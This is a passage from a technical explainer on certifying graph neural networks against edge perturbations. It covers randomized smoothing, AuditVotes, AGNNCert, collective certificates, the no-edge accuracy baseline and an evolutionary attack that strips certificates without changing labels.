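If the network is correct on 90% of the clean graph's copies, the least robust classifier is correct on every copy that contains the edge, because those copies almost disappear after the deletion. That accounts for 60 percentage points. The other 30 have to come from copies that lack the edge, so the classifier is correct on three-quarters of those. After the deletion, its share of correct votes is

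$$0.001 + \tfrac{0.3}{0.4}\times 0.999 \approx 0.75$$

This is above one half, so no classifier with a 90% vote on the clean graph can lose its majority through this deletion. The calculation is the same for every edge, so the guarantee covers any single deletion. With a vote of 75%, the calculation gives 0.38, which is too low for a guarantee. The vote must be about 80% or more.

For larger budgets, the method sorts the copies by how many of the changed pairs the random process flipped. With r₊ additions and r₋ deletions there are r₊ + r₋ + 1 groups, however large the graph is. If the smoothing never adds edges (p₊ = 0), the vote needed to certify r deletions is

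$$p > 1 - \tfrac12\, p_-^{\,r}$$

| Deletion probability p₋ | 1 deletion | 2 deletions | 3 deletions | 5 deletions | 10 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 80% | 92% | 96.8% | 99.5% | 99.995% |
| 0.8 | 60% | 68% | 74.4% | 83.6% | 94.6% |

More smoothing lowers the required vote but makes a strong vote harder to get, because the network has to classify each node with only a fifth of its edges.

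Additions are harder to certify. With p₋ = 0.4 and p₊ = 0.001, 99.9% of the clean graph's copies lack a given absent edge, but only 40% lack it after an attacker adds it. A classifier that is correct only on copies without the edge would lose its majority, so certification requires at least 99.92% of the vote. Raising p₊ to 0.1 would lower the requirement to 91.7%, but would also give each paper in Cora-ML about 300 random neighbours.

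Bojchevski and colleagues also found edge additions difficult to certify, more so than any other change they tested. APPNP, which spreads class scores by PageRank, had more certified predictions under edge changes than a GCN or a graph attention network, but they concluded that none of the three was really robust.

### Sampling error and the smoothed classifier

Nobody can compute p exactly, because there are too many possible copies. Bojchevski and colleagues draw a million random copies, count the votes and use the Clopper–Pearson interval to calculate a lower bound on p. They allow each node's bound at most a 1% chance of being too high, so over 1,000 test nodes, up to ten bounds could be wrong on average. A defender who wants all 1,000 bounds to hold at once must use a much smaller error probability for each.

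The number of samples matters most when the required vote is close to 100%. If all 1,000 copies receive the correct label, the lower bound on p is only 99.54%, which isn't enough to certify one addition in the example above. If all 10,000 copies do, the bound rises to 99.95% and the certificate succeeds.

The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier. The original network may still misclassify the node when one particular edge is removed, because the resulting graph is only one of a huge number of possible copies and has little effect on the vote. A bank that certifies the smoothed version of its fraud detector but runs the ordinary detector therefore has no guarantee about the predictions it uses. For the certificate to apply, the bank has to make its predictions by vote too, which means running the network many times.

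### Recovering accuracy from noisy copies

Randomly adding edges can make the smoothed classifier very inaccurate. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that accuracy falls below 50% at p₊ = 0.1. On Citeseer, with smoothing strong enough to certify up to 20 added edges, the plain method's clean and certified accuracy were both 14.7%. Citeseer has six classes, so this is about the accuracy of a classifier that gives every paper the same label, which would be perfectly robust but useless.

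AuditVotes makes two changes and tests them on nodes that were absent from training. The first rewires each random copy of the graph before the network classifies it, removing edges between nodes with dissimilar features and adding edges between similar ones. This raised clean accuracy on Citeseer to 70.9%. The standard certificate still applies because it holds for any base classifier, including one that begins by rewiring its input.

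Second, AuditVotes discards votes in which the network has low confidence. Lai and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 72.6% against 20 added edges when both changes are used. They also state a theorem that the guarantee holds for any filter.

Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, dispute the second step. They show that a certificate can be false if it uses the share of correct votes among those the filter keeps, because the ordinary calculation ignores how the attacker's change affects which votes pass the filter.

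The single-deletion example shows how this can happen on a graph. Suppose the network is correct and confident on every copy that contains the edge and wrong on every copy without it, but only 5% of the wrong votes are confident enough to keep. On the clean graph, correct votes make up 60% of all copies and kept wrong votes make up 2%, so 96.8% of the kept votes are correct, well above the required 80%. But after the deletion nearly every copy lacks the edge, so almost all the kept votes are wrong and the predicted label changes. Counting the discarded votes in the total avoids the mistake, because 60% correct is too low for a certificate.

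Khilji and colleagues tested the image version of AuditVotes, not the graph version. In 12 of 128 selected images, they found a label change within the distance the method had declared safe. On the full CIFAR-10 test set, the filtered calculation reported 60.1% certified accuracy at one distance, while a valid calculation for the same classifier gave 32.0%. Smoothing without a filter gave 39.2%, so the filter made the provable result worse.

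The 72.6% on Citeseer is therefore not a safe lower bound if the graph version uses the share of kept votes in the same way. Recounting with the discarded votes included would show whether the figure holds.

### Voting over disjoint parts of a graph

A vote doesn't need random copies. Li and Wang (2025), in *AGNNCert*, divide the graph's edges among T subgraphs, each of which keeps all the nodes and their features. A fixed hash function, which turns the names of an edge's two nodes into a number, decides where the edge goes:

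$$\text{subgraph}(u,v) = \big(\text{hash}(u,v) \bmod T\big) + 1$$

The network classifies the target in each subgraph, and the class with the most votes wins. Adding or deleting an edge changes only the subgraph to which the hash function assigns that edge, so an attacker who flips m edges changes at most m votes.

Suppose 100 subgraphs give 70 votes to the correct class and 20 to the runner-up. At worst, each flip moves one vote from the first to the second, which narrows the gap by two. After 24 flips, the correct class still leads by 46 to 44. After 25, the two classes tie, and AGNNCert breaks ties in favour of the class with the lower number. If c_a and c_b are the vote counts of the winner a and the runner-up b, the prediction is safe for up to

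$$M = \left\lfloor \frac{c_a - c_b - \mathbf 1[a > b]}{2} \right\rfloor$$

edge flips. The method involves no sampling, so the guarantee has no error probability. It also holds against an attacker who knows the hash function, because the proof already assumes that every flip changes a different vote in the most damaging way. The bound may be pessimistic, since many flips would be too far from the target to change any vote.

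Li and Wang report about 70% certified accuracy for node classification with 200 arbitrary edge changes, and about 60% for graph classification with ten. For comparison, the plain method had 14.7% certified accuracy on Citeseer with 20 additions.

A second version of AGNNCert also handles injected nodes. It treats each undirected edge as two directed ones and assigns all of a node's outgoing edges to the same subgraph. A fraudster's new account can then influence other accounts in only one subgraph, so it changes at most one vote even if it connects to thousands of accounts.

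AGNNCert needs T runs of the network, whereas smoothing may need tens of thousands or more. On PubMed, Li and Wang's certificates took 45 seconds, while a smoothing method against injected nodes took almost 17 hours with 50,000 random copies. An ordinary GCN took 0.02 seconds to predict. On a graph of 2.4 million Amazon products, voting over 80 subgraphs raised test time from about one second to 107 seconds and lowered clean accuracy from 72% to 68%.

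### Certifying many predictions together

Schuchardt and colleagues' collective certificate covers attacks on many nodes at once. It uses the fact that a single perturbed graph has to cause all the errors. It combines the separate certificates for each node by calculating how an attacker would best divide one budget among the nodes.

For an attacker who deletes edges, let k_v be the smallest number of deletions that node v's own certificate fails to cover. Let Ψ_v be the edges in v's receptive field, and let z_e be 1 if the attacker deletes edge e. The number of predictions in the target set T that are sure to stay the same is at least

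$$\min_z \sum_{v\in T} \mathbf 1\Big[\sum_{e\in\Psi_v} z_e < k_v\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_e z_e \le B,\;\; z_e\in\{0,1\}$$

Deletions outside a node's receptive field don't count against its certificate.

Suppose 20 accounts form four separate groups of five, and each account has a certificate for two deletions but not three. With a global budget of six deletions, the certificates taken separately guarantee nothing. But to change any prediction in a group, the attacker has to delete at least three edges there. Six deletions can therefore change predictions in at most two groups, so at least ten predictions stay the same.

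Solving this problem exactly can be slow on a large graph, so Schuchardt and colleagues also allow fractional values. This gives a linear program whose answer is still a valid lower bound. They can add local budgets or a limit on how many nodes the attacker controls, even if the separate certificates have no such limits.

The improvement depends on small receptive fields. If the attacker can also add edges, which enlarge receptive fields, Ψ_v has to include every pair of nodes that could affect the prediction for v. With two layers and two additions, that may be every pair in the graph. Smoothing that adds random edges has a similar effect, because any node can then appear near the target in some copy. The large gain on Citeseer was for changes to features, and gains against added edges could be much smaller.

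### The accuracy of a network that ignores edges

Because no edge flip can affect a network that ignores edges, its certified accuracy equals its clean accuracy at every budget. A certificate for a graph network is therefore of practical interest only if

$$\text{accuracy without edges} \;<\; \text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{clean accuracy}$$

Below the left-hand limit, the defender would get a stronger guarantee by ignoring the edges.

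In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning*, Gosch, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply this test to certificates for changes to the training graph. They treat any certified accuracy below the baseline as trivial and leave it out of their plots. The table compares their networks' clean accuracies with those Li and Wang report for the first version of AGNNCert with a GCN. The networks and data splits differ between the two papers, so small differences in accuracy mean little.

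| Dataset | No edges | GCN | APPNP | AGNNCert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 74.0% | 78.8% | 85.1% | 70% |
| Citeseer | 70.4% | 67.5% | 72.3% | 65% |
| PubMed | 73.1% | 83.7% | 87.5% | 81% |

A certificate can be useful only in a narrow range. On Cora-ML, a certificate for this GCN would have to certify an accuracy between 74.0% and 78.8%. On Citeseer, no certificate for this GCN could pass the test, because the GCN is less accurate than the network without edges even before an attack. AuditVotes' disputed 72.6% on Citeseer would be only about two points above the baseline.

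AGNNCert's figure of about 70% at 200 edge changes looks much less impressive by this standard. Its voting classifier is robust to edge changes mainly because it hardly uses edges. The vote gap can't exceed the number of subgraphs, so a guarantee for 200 changes needs at least 400 subgraphs. Li and Wang's version of Cora-ML has 8,416 edges, so with 400 subgraphs each gets about 21 edges on average for 2,995 papers. At least 98% of the papers in an average subgraph have no neighbours. A paper with six neighbours has an edge in at most six of the 400 subgraphs, so at least 394 of its votes depend only on its own features.

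On PubMed, AGNNCert's clean accuracy is eight points above the baseline. Much of this difference may come from how the networks were built and trained, since AGNNCert's subgraphs are sparse there too and Gosch and colleagues' baseline network has only eight hidden units. A fair test would train a network without edges on Li and Wang's own data split and compare its accuracy with AGNNCert's certified accuracy at each budget.

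Gosch and colleagues found the same weakness in poisoning certificates that divide the edges and train a separate network on each part. On Cora-ML, the vote became less accurate than the baseline with more than about 30 parts. PGNNCert, which divides the graph much as AGNNCert does, stayed below the baseline on every dataset they tested. They addressed this by predicting extra edges within each part before the final training, which raised certified accuracy above the baseline for some budgets. These results cover changes to the training data, so they don't give lower bounds for test-time attacks.

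Dividing a dense graph should do less harm. The Amazon products have about 50 neighbours each, so with 80 subgraphs a product keeps an average of 0.6 edges per subgraph. The baseline, a network that ignores edges, is also much less accurate when the features are uninformative. If the label is the number of connected components, it can do little better than guess, and almost any certified accuracy would beat it.

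### Attacks that reduce the certified share

An attacker may want to remove certificates instead of changing labels. Akhondzadeh and colleagues used EvA, their evolutionary search, to remove certificates from a smoothed classifier on Cora-ML. The classifier was a GPRGNN trained against PR-BCD and smoothed with p₋ = 0.4 and p₊ = 0.001. Its certificates covered up to three deletions and no additions.

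The attack scores each candidate graph by the share of nodes that keep a certificate. To save time, it reuses the random copies of the clean graph and redraws only the pairs that the candidate has changed. It also calculates the required vote only once, by binary search, and counts how many nodes are above it.

With a 5% budget, certified accuracy fell below the accuracy of a network that ignores edges, while the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy stayed the same. Checking accuracy on labelled nodes would therefore not reveal the attack.

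The attack works because a certificate requires a much larger share of the vote than a correct prediction does. With these settings, certifying a node against three deletions requires about 96.8% of the vote, while predicting its label correctly requires only a bare majority. An attacker who lowers a node's vote from 98% to 95% therefore removes its certificate without changing its label.

This doesn't refute any certificate. The certificates on the clean graph guarantee that labels stay the same on every graph with up to three fewer edges. EvA's graphs can have many more changes, including additions, so most of them are outside that set. Even within the set, the certificates guarantee only the label, not the size of the vote. In the single-deletion example, a 90% vote is enough for a certificate, and the deletion may reduce it to 75%. The label would stay the same, but the new graph would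 lack the 80% vote needed for its own certificate.

The attack does matter to someone who uses certificates to decide which predictions to trust. If a bank sends every account without a certificate to a human reviewer, an attacker could overwhelm the reviewers without changing any labels.

In practice, the defender computes certificates on the observed graph, which may already contain an attacker's edges. Bojchevski and colleagues point out that this makes certificates for deletions useful. If a fraudster has added up to three edges, deleting them from the observed graph gives the clean graph. A certificate for up to three deletions therefore proves that the added edges did not change the smoothed classifier's prediction, though that prediction may have been wrong already.
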